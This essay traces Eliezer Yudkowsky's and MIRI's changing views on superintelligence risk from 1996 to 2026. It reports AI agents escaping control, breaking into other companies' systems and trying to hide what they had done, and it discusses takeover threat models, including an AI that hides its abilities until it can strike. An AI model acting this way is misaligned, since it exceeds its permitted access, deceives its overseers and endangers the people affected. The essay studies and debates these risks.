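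A science fiction story Yudkowsky was trying to write finally changed his view. It involved a physical effect, neither intelligent nor evolved, that forced a certain outcome. If the outcome had to happen, so did the whole chain of events leading to it. Until then he had thought of natural selection and intelligence as opposites. The story gave him a third case, and he looked for what all three had in common. Each narrows the future to a small share of the possible outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

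Yudkowsky now saw a mind as a physical system with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a utility function that scores each outcome. This new definition left out wanting. When people hear that a machine has a goal, they tend to imagine someone who might question the goal or realise that the programmers meant something else, but they don't imagine this of a physical effect that makes one outcome happen.

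In standard notation, such a system picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(o given a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P is the probability that the model gives an outcome if the system takes the action, and U is the outcome's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one action has a 90 per cent chance of curing a disease and another has a 90 per cent chance of filling a warehouse with paperclips. A machine that scores the cure at 1 and the paperclips at 0 will choose the cure, by 0.9 to 0. If we swap the two scores and leave the model alone, the machine chooses the paperclips. Now make both machines cleverer, so that each succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The first gets better at curing the disease and the second gets better at making paperclips. Intelligence improves the predictions and the search for useful actions, but it does not change the scores unless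 the scores themselves favour changing them.

### The premise that fell

This removes the second step of the early argument, which was that if anything has objective value, a superintelligence will find it and act on it. A machine could discover a moral truth and use it only to make predictions, as it might use the boiling point of water.

In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky recalls why it had seemed natural to believe that superintelligence must bring "supermorality" with it. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. But these examples show at most that a mind needs intelligence to have sophisticated ethics, not that intelligence is enough. He had also assumed, without argument, that what is right must be the same as what would persuade every possible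 mind.

Without this step there is no longer a reason to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. The arithmetic of 1999 could ignore the possibility that nothing has value, because it adds zero to every option. It can't ignore the possibility that some things have value and the AI pursues something else. Let q be the probability that the AI pursues what has value, G the value of the result if it does, and L the loss if it doesn't. Assuming that something has value, building the AI is worth

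qG − (1 − q)L

In the early argument, q was 1 for any superintelligence, so the answer was always G. If G and L are both 100 and q is 0.1 (invented numbers again), the answer is (0.1 × 100) − (0.9 × 100) = −80. Doing nothing is then better, if it is worth zero. How to raise q, which the early argument did not cover, becomes the most important question.

We can't infer from the new idea how small q is. One reader objected under the post that not every mind is an optimization process of this kind, and Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not. He could refute the claim that every superintelligence will be good with just one possible kind that would not be. But he would also need to show which goals the machines people actually build would have, and how single-mindedly they would pursue them, to establish that those machines are likely to be dangerous.

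Some philosophers hold that any fully rational mind that recognises a moral truth will want to act on it. They could say that a machine like the one above is not fully rational. But it could still be very good at getting what it scores highly, and that ability would make it dangerous.

### The verdict on the old design, and the decision to stop

Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1997 design would certainly have wiped out the human species, and done so "pointlessly". He thought that, to the extent the design made sense at all, it would have turned everything it could ever reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

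A reader complained that he had not explained how the new idea led to this verdict. One possible explanation lies in the AI without goals that he had described to Bostrom in 1999. It would start by pursuing whatever helps with almost any goal, which includes computers and energy as well as thinking. If it never found a reason to prefer one final goal, it would keep collecting computers and energy, and would have no reason to spare people who were in the way. Nobody ever built this AI, so this is a judgement about a rough design.

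By 1998 Yudkowsky had accepted that a superintelligence might kill everyone, and he was willing to risk it because he thought the machine would serve something better. In 2002 he stopped believing that our deaths would achieve anything worthwhile, which is why "pointlessly" is the important word in his verdict.

Yudkowsky dates this to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another of the 2008 posts. He did not accept having no code ready to run as an excuse, because he had fully intended to write it. He also refused to say that he had almost destroyed the world, because he thought that would flatter him. He had to say "I'm not ready to write code", knowing that he would lose status among AI researchers, who respected projects with programmers. He thought he had failed to stop in 2001 mainly because he shared their attitude and had never felt that failure could really happen.

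*Creating Friendly AI* contains the kind of reasoning he says he gave up. In 2001 he was prepared to launch an AI before he was completely sure of it, if the extra safety from waiting was small compared with the risk that nanotechnological war, biological warfare or someone else's unfriendly AI would destroy the world first. In the 2008 post he says his mistake was to tolerate a risk he did not understand, and that he should have refused to go on until he knew it was safe.

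Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, doubted this would work. He commented that anyone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things. He also thought the solution would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the cautious group would probably not be first. Another reader replied that there is no point in building powerful AI faster unless you know the outcome will be good. That is a good reason not to build a dangerous AI yourself, but it does not address Legg's worry that someone else will build one.

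### How far to trust the 2008 account

Yudkowsky wrote these posts about six years after the events. He warned that memory fades, that he couldn't stand reading his old work, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. He remembered the important events but was unsure of their order, "let alone what year". One reader thought most of this had happened about a year earlier, and remembered feeling relieved when a work, probably *Creating Friendly AI*, came out in late 2000 or early 2001. But version 1.0 came out in June 2001, so unless the reader had seen an earlier draft, that memory was slightly wrong too.

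Texts from the time support Yudkowsky's claim that he recognised the danger before he changed his plans. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, posted to the SL4 list on 15 June 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) complained that the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil wanted to believe the Singularity was both inevitable and benevolent. Yudkowsky thought it might not happen, or might go wrong, and that people could improve the chances of a good one. But he also criticised Kurzweil for not using his resources to accelerate it.

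The break was probably less sudden than Yudkowsky remembered. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he had already described a thermostat as something that steers a room towards a small region of all its possible physical states, which is very close to the idea he remembers reaching through his story a year or more later. He had also answered the fear that AIs would pursue their own goals by saying that such goals do not appear from nowhere. He discussed an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and exterminates humanity by turning the solar system into computing material. He presented this as a sceptic's example and hoped that an AI with a full understanding of friendly behaviour would avoid it. He had therefore published most of the ideas by 2001, but he seems to have first generalised them and applied them to his own earlier design in 2002.

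Yudkowsky also made his younger self sound more naive than he was. He wrote in 2008 that until 2001 he had assumed that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. But by 1998 he was already writing that superintelligences might kill us all. He may have meant something narrower, that he saw no danger to the future as a whole, which he cared about more than human survival at the time.

The late 2002 date for Yudkowsky's realisation is hard to check. A reader quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, if anyone would pay at least $100 million a year for it. He wrote that too few people cared, and that meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computers kept getting more powerful. The reader couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after his realisation. If it was after, he still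 felt he was in a race even though he had stopped planning to code.

Two other texts make it unlikely that he invented the story in 2008. In an update to his theory of Friendly AI, current as of May 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that it would be more accurate to call the AI a "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process", so he already thought of it as an optimization process by then. On a page of his website, he also disowns everything he produced in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". The page lists the book containing his 2002 chapter as due in late 2006, and the book came out in 2007, so he probably disowned this work before he wrote the autobiographical posts. However, the page also uses the name the institute adopted in 2013, so someone has edited it since.

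Yudkowsky has used different dates to separate his early work from his later work. On his home page, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The 2002 chapter came after that cutoff. He still considered it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved, but no longer thought it useful for building AI.

The evidence that Yudkowsky decided to stop planning to code is mostly his own account. The institute did not change the wording of its stated purpose until 2007, though an organisation can keep its aim while its researchers return to theory. The page that disowns his early work describes a theoretical research programme of this kind, to develop a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself.

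In the original version of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had believed the "Singularity" was invulnerable. The edited version on Read the Sequences replaces that word with "intelligence explosion", so a reader who has only that version could easily mistake which terms he was using in 2008.

### What changed his mind

By his account, Yudkowsky changed his mind through an argument about what intelligence is. He doesn't mention any experiment or AI behaviour that alarmed him. Fabulich, Bostrom and Gilliam had all questioned parts of his view, and his concern for Atkins gave him a reason to work on the problem in detail. The unfinished story then gave him the example he needed to generalise. Two years of practice at technical work may have mattered as much as any of these, since he had met some of the same objections in 1999 and found ways around them.

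One hostile reader thought it absurd to expect to solve AI by sitting and thinking very hard, and said that Yudkowsky's position was safe from criticism only because he never tested it. That is a fair complaint about any claim to know how to build a Friendly AI, or how likely an unfriendly one is. It has less force against the argument that changed Yudkowsky's mind, which was about what kinds of mind are possible. Anyone can check that argument without running an experiment or relying on his memory of how he came to it.

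## From a solvable danger to expected extinction, 2004 to 2026

In 2004 Yudkowsky believed that a carelessly designed superintelligence would kill everyone, and he planned to build a safe one first. By 2025 he thought nobody could build a safe one with present methods, and he wanted governments to stop everyone from trying. He remembers late 2002 as the moment he gave up his first plan, but the change between 2004 and 2025 had no single turning point. He kept describing much the same danger while, over many years, he lost confidence that anyone would solve the problem in time.

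### The plan to build it first

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided the work into three problems. The builders had to keep the AI's goal fixed while it rewrote its own code, which he thought "relatively straightforward" in theory. They had to choose something good for it to do. The hardest problem was finding a way to define goals that did not automatically wipe out the human species. An AI that learned to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

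In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should do roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wish we were, so far as our wishes then agreed. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A machine that gives him box A has obeyed him without helping him. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require much more agreement among people to steer the future towards an outcome than to prevent one. If it found people's wishes too chaotic to work out, it should call a programmer or shut itself down. These safeguards assume that the builders can still correct the machine.

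He was already gloomy about the odds, though he wrote that the goal was "not to put up a good fight, but to win". He asked whether humanity could field even a "non-pathetic force" in its own defence. He thought wiping out the species was the easier engineering problem, because people could do it by trying designs until some worked, without necessarily knowing why, and combining them into a program that improved itself.

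He made the case to a wider readership in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 academic book on global catastrophic risks. He warned that people would conclude too early that they understood AI. To illustrate this, he retold a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that army researchers had trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network had instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days.

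The chapter also sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Some need one group with enough talent and money, others need most voters or most countries, and others fail if even one small group refuses to take part. Yudkowsky called this last kind unworkable. He had a reason to prefer action by one group, since he expected that a single project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest, as he argued against the economist Robin Hanson that year.

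By 2010, outsiders already took the institute to be predicting disaster by default. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) that the institute believed most possible designs for a superhuman mind would not fit our complex and fragile values well enough to keep people around. Goertzel thought this made sense if one accepted the premises, but he did not accept them. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell described the institute's remedy, which was to develop a theory of Friendliness and either use it to build a Friendly AI or share it so that others were more likely to build one. The argument seemed to him to skip important steps.

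The institute's priorities in August 2011 fit that description. The first core strategy in the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) is to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory. The other two are to attract people and money, and to run the organisation better. None involves asking governments to slow AI down. Under the plan, Yudkowsky was to finish his books on rationality and return to research.

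### Stuck on the easy part

In 2011 Yudkowsky told the mathematician John Baez that he still thought self-improving AI was the best way to ensure that intelligent life from Earth survived and flourished. He planned to finish his book, study mathematics for at least a year, and work out a decision theory for self-modifying machines. He would then build the AI and run it, though he acknowledged that this might be an idealistic dream.

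Yudkowsky was having trouble with the decision theory. He had an informal argument that a clever AI would keep its goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI should refuse changes to its goals for the same reason. But Yudkowsky could not turn this into a proof, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

Suppose an AI will adopt a new version of itself only if it can prove that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same proof system, T, then T has to prove the following for every statement P:

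if T proves P, then P

Löb's theorem says that any formal system T at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if it can also prove P. Let P be "0 = 1". If T proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it also proves that 0 = 1, and nothing it proves can be trusted. A trustworthy T therefore can't prove that its own proofs are reliable, so the cautious AI rejects even an exact copy of its own reasoning.

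This is part of the problem Yudkowsky had called relatively straightforward in 2004. Seven years later he was still working on it, and he had ranked the other two problems as harder. This helps explain his later pessimism about theory, and it shows that he had misjudged the difficulty of a problem central to his work.

In a discussion with Baez's readers the same year, he explained why the problem deserved money, writing that the odds of badly made AI wiping us out were "easily larger than 10%". If somebody could show that the chance was under 1%, he said, he would turn to other neglected risks such as nanotechnology. The 10% figure was therefore a lower bound rather than an estimate, so it can't be used as a baseline for measuring how far his pessimism later rose.

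He declined to make up an arrival date for such an AI. One reader recalled him saying that he spent about half his planning effort on scenarios with a Singularity before 2040 and half on later ones, though the reader put a question mark after the year. This split is about timing and shouldn't be read as a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

### Giving up on a solution in time

According to a history on its website, MIRI spent 2013 to 2018 on the mathematical foundations of alignment. In 2017, the money and progress in AI made its leaders more concerned that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon, and they added research that relied more on engineering. In 2020 they became pessimistic about either the field or their own research producing results in time. MIRI describes what it did next as "chasing what scraps of hope remained". The history was written afterwards, but it is probably reliable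 on this point because organisations seldom invent failures of their main programme.

In October 2017, Yudkowsky published an essay called *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He gave no date for the arrival of such an AI, but argued that no event before then would make it socially acceptable for everyone to worry at once. He cited a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did so when two actors beside them pretended not to care. He thought a fire alarm works because people who hear it know they won't look foolish for leaving. Because he expected no such alarm for AI, he thought people should start work on alignment straight away.

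On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote in the first line that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke.

He proposed measuring a project's dignity by how much it adds to the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so that each doubling of the odds is worth one bit. To use invented numbers, raising the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 is worth as much as raising them from 1:1 to 2:1, although the first adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival and the second adds about 17. This gives people who expect to lose a reason to keep working. In 2004 he had dismissed putting up a good fight as the wrong goal, but he was now offering a way to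 measure how good a fight people put up.

Two months later he listed his reasons in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He said he would accept a powerful AI that did something useful enough to protect the world and had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he argued that nobody knew how to build even that, and that researchers would have to succeed on their first critical try. He did not claim that alignment is impossible, and wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work.

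### Asking governments to stop

ChatGPT's success made far more people willing to discuss extinction from AI, and Yudkowsky took his case to them. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. He did not sign it, because he thought it asked for too little. In his essay for TIME he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like present circumstances, the most likely result was that everyone would die.

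He also wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the ban, by air strike if necessary. This follows from the problem he had described in 2008. If one group can kill everyone, a ban fails as soon as one group ignores it, and he had called that kind of strategy unworkable. A ban becomes more workable if a coalition of countries can force the rest to comply. He was still not confident that the world would cooperate, but he no longer saw a better alternative.

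MIRI formally made the same turn the following year, making public communication and policy its top priority in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). It had become more pessimistic that people would solve alignment in time, and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

In September 2025, MIRI (2025) considered a world in which every country banned frontier AI development except for a single project under tight international control. It wrote that "by far the likeliest outcome" was still that everyone would die. In 2004, Yudkowsky had hoped that one careful group would build advanced AI before anyone else, but MIRI now expected even a careful group with no rivals to fail.

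Its researchers also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposed halting dangerous advances in AI capability until development could go ahead without risks such as extinction. People would keep the safe AI applications they already had.

### Why the pessimism grew

Much of the change came from how companies learned to build AI. In deep learning, engineers choose the general shape of a neural network and a way of scoring its output, and an automatic process then adjusts billions of numbers until the scores improve. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* compares the resulting networks to black boxes. In 2004, Yudkowsky had described a similar approach, keeping whatever works without necessarily knowing why, as an easy way to wipe out the species. The old theory was also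 hard to apply to these networks. Someone who discovers the right goal can't simply write it into a trained network, because nobody knows which numbers to change.

In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky argued that rewarding an AI with a thumbs up for good results will not make it want good things once it is smarter than its trainers. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he said he knew of "nothing resembling a real engineering plan for us surviving" that he could criticise. Not knowing a system's goals is a good reason to worry, but by itself it supports only uncertainty about what the system will do. A confident forecast of extinction also needs an argument that nearly all the goals it might have are deadly.

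The failure of MIRI's research is also weaker evidence than it first appears. It shows that a small group could not solve the problem as they had framed it, which was in terms of machines that prove things about their own code. Companies went on to build systems that don't work that way. Someone who always doubted MIRI's framing will learn little from the failure about whether other methods can work.

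Competition between companies removed another source of hope. The old plan needed a cautious project to be in the lead, but the leaders are now companies whose stated aim, according to Bensinger and colleagues, is AI that can do anything a human can do. Competition makes it more likely that someone will build superintelligence soon and with little care. But it can't be the main reason to expect extinction once superintelligence is built, because MIRI expects the same result from a single project with no competitors.

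The remaining claim is that there will be no second try. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt to align a superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of success. If people survive their failures and can try five times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If the first failure kills everyone, the chance stays at 30 per cent. In a September 2024 briefing, MIRI (2024) argued that waiting to see what happens is probably not survivable, because a superintelligent adversary would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively.

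The chance of success depends on how much people can learn from the failures of weaker systems, which they survive. If those failures resemble the ones to come, each gives people practice, and 30 per cent underestimates their chance of success on the attempt whose failure they would not survive. Yudkowsky expects the important problems to appear only when an AI is powerful enough to defeat humanity, a view he has held since he first expected a seed AI to pass the human level quickly.

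### The argument of the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought these ideas together for a general audience. Even opponents treat it as the version to answer. Critics at the AI company Mechanize, in an essay that a LessWrong user reposted with comments as *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, wrote that it comes closer than anything else to "a canonical case for AI doom". In steps, and in wording that is not the book's own, the argument runs:

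1. AI will not stop at the human level, so companies that keep going will eventually build superintelligence.
2. Developers train AIs without choosing their goals directly, so a superintelligence will have goals that its makers did not intend.
3. Almost none of those goals are best served by leaving people alive, so its plans will conflict with our survival.
4. In such a conflict, the superintelligence wins.
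5. Nobody gets to correct the mistake afterwards.
6. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone dies.

Bensinger and colleagues use the board game Go as their example for the first step. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. MIRI's 2024 briefing uses the crabgrass on the site of a planned car park as its example for the third. We don't hate the crabgrass, but we care little about it and want the land for something else.

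Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares compares the fourth step to a chess game against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. Soares is sure Carlsen would win, but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate. The book's story of an AI that escapes from its laboratory and eventually releases a virus illustrates one way people might lose, but the argument does not depend on it.

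The conclusion applies to any group anywhere that builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", as Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes it. It leaves open whether anyone will build one, and whether people could build a safe one by other means.

It also requires great confidence in every step. A reader who gives each of the first five steps a probability of 0.9, assuming the steps before it hold, should give all five together a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. To reach 0.9 overall, the reader would have to give each step about 0.98. One sympathetic reviewer accepts the argument but would add "probably" before "dies", and a reader can do the same without finding any one step weak.

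The second and third steps draw heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and one result was a taste for sweet things. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Training a mind to achieve one thing can therefore produce a mind that wants something else, and the difference may show only when that mind becomes clever enough to create new options.

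*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* draws the opposite conclusion from this example. Where food is plentiful, our taste for sugar makes us ill and less fertile, so a calorie-free sweetener like sucralose brings us closer to what evolution was selecting for. Our desire for sucralose is also limited. We don't give up food to eat more of it, or kill other animals to make more. If humans are the model, a mind with slightly wrong goals might want moderate amounts of many things and even repair some of its own faults.

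A defender can answer that the comparison only has to show that a trained mind can want something other than what its training rewarded. The outcome then depends on how much power that mind has and whether it cares about anyone in its way. People with moderate wants have destroyed the habitats of many species without meaning to harm them. The reviewer, too, calls the basic logic sensible.

I find this reply convincing against the idea that moderate wants are enough to make a powerful mind safe.

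It does not settle the third step, because people have also protected species they had no use for. The argument is still weakest on whether a trained AI would care about us even a little, and whether that would be enough.

### Statements from 2025 and 2026

Bensinger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that they could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. This range is much less specific than Yudkowsky's 2001 guess of "around 2008 or 2010".

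Yudkowsky's most extreme probability comes from a New York Times reporter's recollection. The reporter wrote in *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) that when they first met, Yudkowsky gave a 99.5 per cent chance that AI would kill the reporter. The reporter did not date the meeting, and a remark in conversation may be less careful than a published estimate.

MIRI (2026) wrote in May that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". MIRI has hardly retreated, though this sounds milder than the book's title. In TIME in 2023, Yudkowsky had also written of the most likely result rather than a certain one, and MIRI's home page still calls human extinction the "default consequence" of superintelligence.

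Soares gave a figure in October 2026. Asked on a podcast whether there was more than a 50 per cent chance that humans won't be around in ten years, he answered that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", Gioino reported. The figure is his and not Yudkowsky's. It also answers a different question from the book, because it includes the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence in that time:

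P(extinction within ten years) = P(someone builds it in time) × P(extinction within ten years, given that)

If Soares puts the last term at 0.95 (an invented number), a total above 0.5 means he sees at least a 53 per cent chance that someone will build it in time. He can therefore be nearly certain of the book's claim and still think people have a fair chance of surviving the decade.

Soares also said that he doesn't think extinction is inevitable. Gioino reported that Soares was somewhat encouraged by an incident in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and often tried to hide what they had done. He was encouraged because people could now see part of what he had been warning about, and the damage did not appear to be permanent.

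In September 2026, Yudkowsky and colleagues celebrated "still being alive and fighting" on the book's anniversary. They recounted how AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI that May, reached the internet and hacked other companies. In the second half of the year, Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, endorsed, on the institute's behalf, a post by Aaron Scher. According to MIRI's list of updates, Scher wrote that the policy world had only recently learned of the danger. In another post on the list, the institute noted that AI chief executives and over a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown.

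The institute has not softened its policy. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reported that the institute had published an article in The Hill asking the American government to lead a global halt. In October, Soares said he could imagine supporting air strikes on data centres in Canada if those centres had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. MIRI also launched an advertising campaign, which *rcc's Shortform* (2026) criticised for saying that superintelligence threatens everything we love without explaining why.

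The table covers the whole period from 1996. Cells are empty where the statement includes no date, probability or advice. "Implied" means that he gave no number and the entry is an interpretation of his words.

| Year | Stated timing | Stated or implied probability of extinction | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | | Low (implied): superintelligences "won't knock us off" | Reach the Singularity as fast as possible |
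| 1998 | | No single figure; anything from 0 to 90 per cent left his support "fairly unaffected" | Reach the Singularity |
| 2001 | 2005 to 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | | Build Friendly AI before nanotechnology destroys the world |
| 2004 | | High unless someone solves the theory (implied) | Solve the theory, then build Friendly AI first |
| 2008 | | | Research Friendly AI early, through one capable group |
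| 2011 | No date given; half of his planning for a Singularity before about 2040 (a reader's recollection) | "Easily larger than 10%" | Finish the decision theory, then build and run the AI |
| 2017 | | | Start alignment work without waiting for an alarm |
| 2022 | | Near certain (implied) | Improve small odds of survival |
| 2023 | | The most likely result under present circumstances | Indefinite worldwide moratorium |
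| Undated, reported in 2025 | | 99.5 per cent (a reporter's recollection) | |
| August 2025, with co-authors | Possible within a year or two; moderately surprising if two decades away | The "expected outcome" with present methods | Aggressive policy response |
| September 2025, book with Soares | | Near certain if anyone builds it with present methods (implied) | Stop anyone from building it |
| May and June 2026, MIRI | | Catastrophe "the most likely outcome" with present methods | Global halt led by the United States |
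| October 2026, Soares only | | Over 50 per cent within ten years | Treat superintelligence as at least as serious as nuclear weapons |

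## Which of Yudkowsky's claims changed and which stayed

Yudkowsky first advised building superintelligence as fast as possible and later advised stopping everyone from building it. Several of the beliefs behind his advice hardly changed, and he still hopes people will build a superintelligence one day.

### Telling a reversal from other changes

A thinker has reversed a claim, moving from asserting it to denying it, if the old and new statements are about the same thing and can't both be true. In 1998 Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would be ethical and might still kill everyone, so he considered "it will be ethical" and "it will kill everyone" compatible at the time. His earlier claim that a superintelligence's goals will be good whoever builds it does conflict with his later claim that, with present methods, they almost certainly won't be.

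A change of degree is a change in how confident someone is in the same claim. Someone whose credence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 (invented numbers) would still bet on the claim at even odds. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 is a reversal, even if it took twenty years, because the person would now bet against the claim.

A person changes strategy when their advice changes but their aims stay the same. We can test for this by asking whether their old advice would follow from their current aims and their old beliefs about the facts. A woman who takes an umbrella on Monday and leaves it at home on Tuesday probably still wants to stay dry but no longer expects rain.

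If only Yudkowsky's emphasis has changed, his early texts should already contain the later claim, perhaps as an aside. *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002) is mostly about whether people who live forever would get bored. Near the end, he remarks that nobody would ever get a better chance to save the world than a human living before the Singularity. He now writes mostly about saving the world and much less about eternal fun, but the two claims were always compatible.

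Finally, a person may believe the same things but say less about some of them in public. We can check this by comparing what they tell different audiences in the same period, as the philosopher Émile P. Torres does in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile review of the 2025 book. Yudkowsky and Soares tell general readers that "Humanity could still decide not to build it", which sounds like a case for never building superintelligence. But MIRI wrote in a footnote to a 2024 report that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, and that it wants people to build them once they know how to do so safely.

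### The claims one by one

Two more texts help date the later positions. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) sets out the institute's case for a general reader. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, published by Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after an AI could pass for human in any one-hour conversation.

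Each source in the table gives the later position.

| Claim | Verdict | Dated source |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | Stayed | MIRI, 2024, quoted in Truthdig: people should build it someday, once they can do so safely |
| It could arrive abruptly | Stayed, perhaps with a change of degree | Econlib, 2016: normal life would probably end within two years of human-level AI |
| Its goals will be good by default | Reversed | Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010: many designs that look safe at first could cause extinction |
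| His own group can build it safely | Reversed as a forecast | MIRI, September 2025: even a single, tightly controlled project would most likely kill everyone |
| Governments should restrict it | Advice reversed, through a change of strategy | Yudkowsky's TIME essay, March 2023: an indefinite worldwide moratorium |
| A transhuman future is desirable | Stayed, with less said in public | Yudkowsky in late 2024, quoted in Truthdig: he objects to a replacement for humans only if it isn't better |
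| The present generation decides the outcome | Stayed | The book of September 2025, quoted in Truthdig: people can still decide not to build it |

The verdict on abruptness is tentative because Yudkowsky gave two years as the point at which he would be shocked, not as his estimate of how long the change would take. In 1999 he had imagined a Singularity within hours. A takeover that fast would also end normal life within two years, so both statements could be true.

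Yudkowsky was once remarkably confident in his own group. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes a text from about 2005 in which he wrote that a new theory of AI might let the project get by with fewer people, though they would "have to be brilliant". He no longer expects his institute to succeed in time, but he still thinks that aligning a superintelligence is possible in principle.

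Yudkowsky's advice on government changed much more than his opinion of regulators. In a 2008 post on Read the Sequences, he cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year and caused at least 20,000. In another post that year, he wrote that his early doubts that governments would do anything sensible about Friendly AI still seemed "pretty true", but that many of his hopes for science and private industry now looked just as mistaken. Two years later, he and colleagues argued that the benefits of AI, and the advantage it would give over competitors, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. A treaty that is hard to enforce can still be the best option left. If he still held his beliefs of 2000 about the race with nanotechnology, his old hostility to regulation would still follow from them.

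Within his view of a transhuman future, Yudkowsky reversed himself on a narrower point. He would still sacrifice humanity for superintelligence in some circumstances, but no longer for just any superintelligence. Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* quotes him in 1998 giving his first allegiance to the Singularity, not to humanity: "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." He admitted then that he didn't know what "They" would do with us. In a recent exchange quoted by Truthdig, he said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. He added that people don't face this choice.

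The last row also leaves out a change. In a 1999 passage that Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that civilisation would keep changing until people either created superintelligence or wiped themselves out, and that his best guess was that "the issue will be settled now". He saw these outcomes as alternatives then, but he now expects superintelligence to cause human extinction. If his proposed halt worked, the present generation would give later ones the chance to decide whether and how to build a superintelligence.

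### The case for a conversion

On one reading, Yudkowsky reversed a central premise, and his conclusion changed as a result. The mix of verdicts in the table fits this reading well, because when someone drops a factual belief, the claims that depend on it should change and the others should stay. Yudkowsky stopped believing that a superintelligence's goals would be good by default, and stopped advising people to build one as fast as possible. He still believed that superintelligence was possible and could transform life for the better. If he had simply grown gloomier or tired of transhumanism, we would expect his hopes for the far future to have faded too.

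He also moved towards people he had learned to distrust. In the post on Read the Sequences about his upbringing, Yudkowsky recalls being "allergized" against anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits. His father used to say that under the present system the government would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. Yudkowsky assumed that people who spoke of risks wanted either easy applause or to regulate the technology out of existence, and any retreat from full speed felt like joining them. This is his own account, but it fits the hostility to regulation in his early plan.

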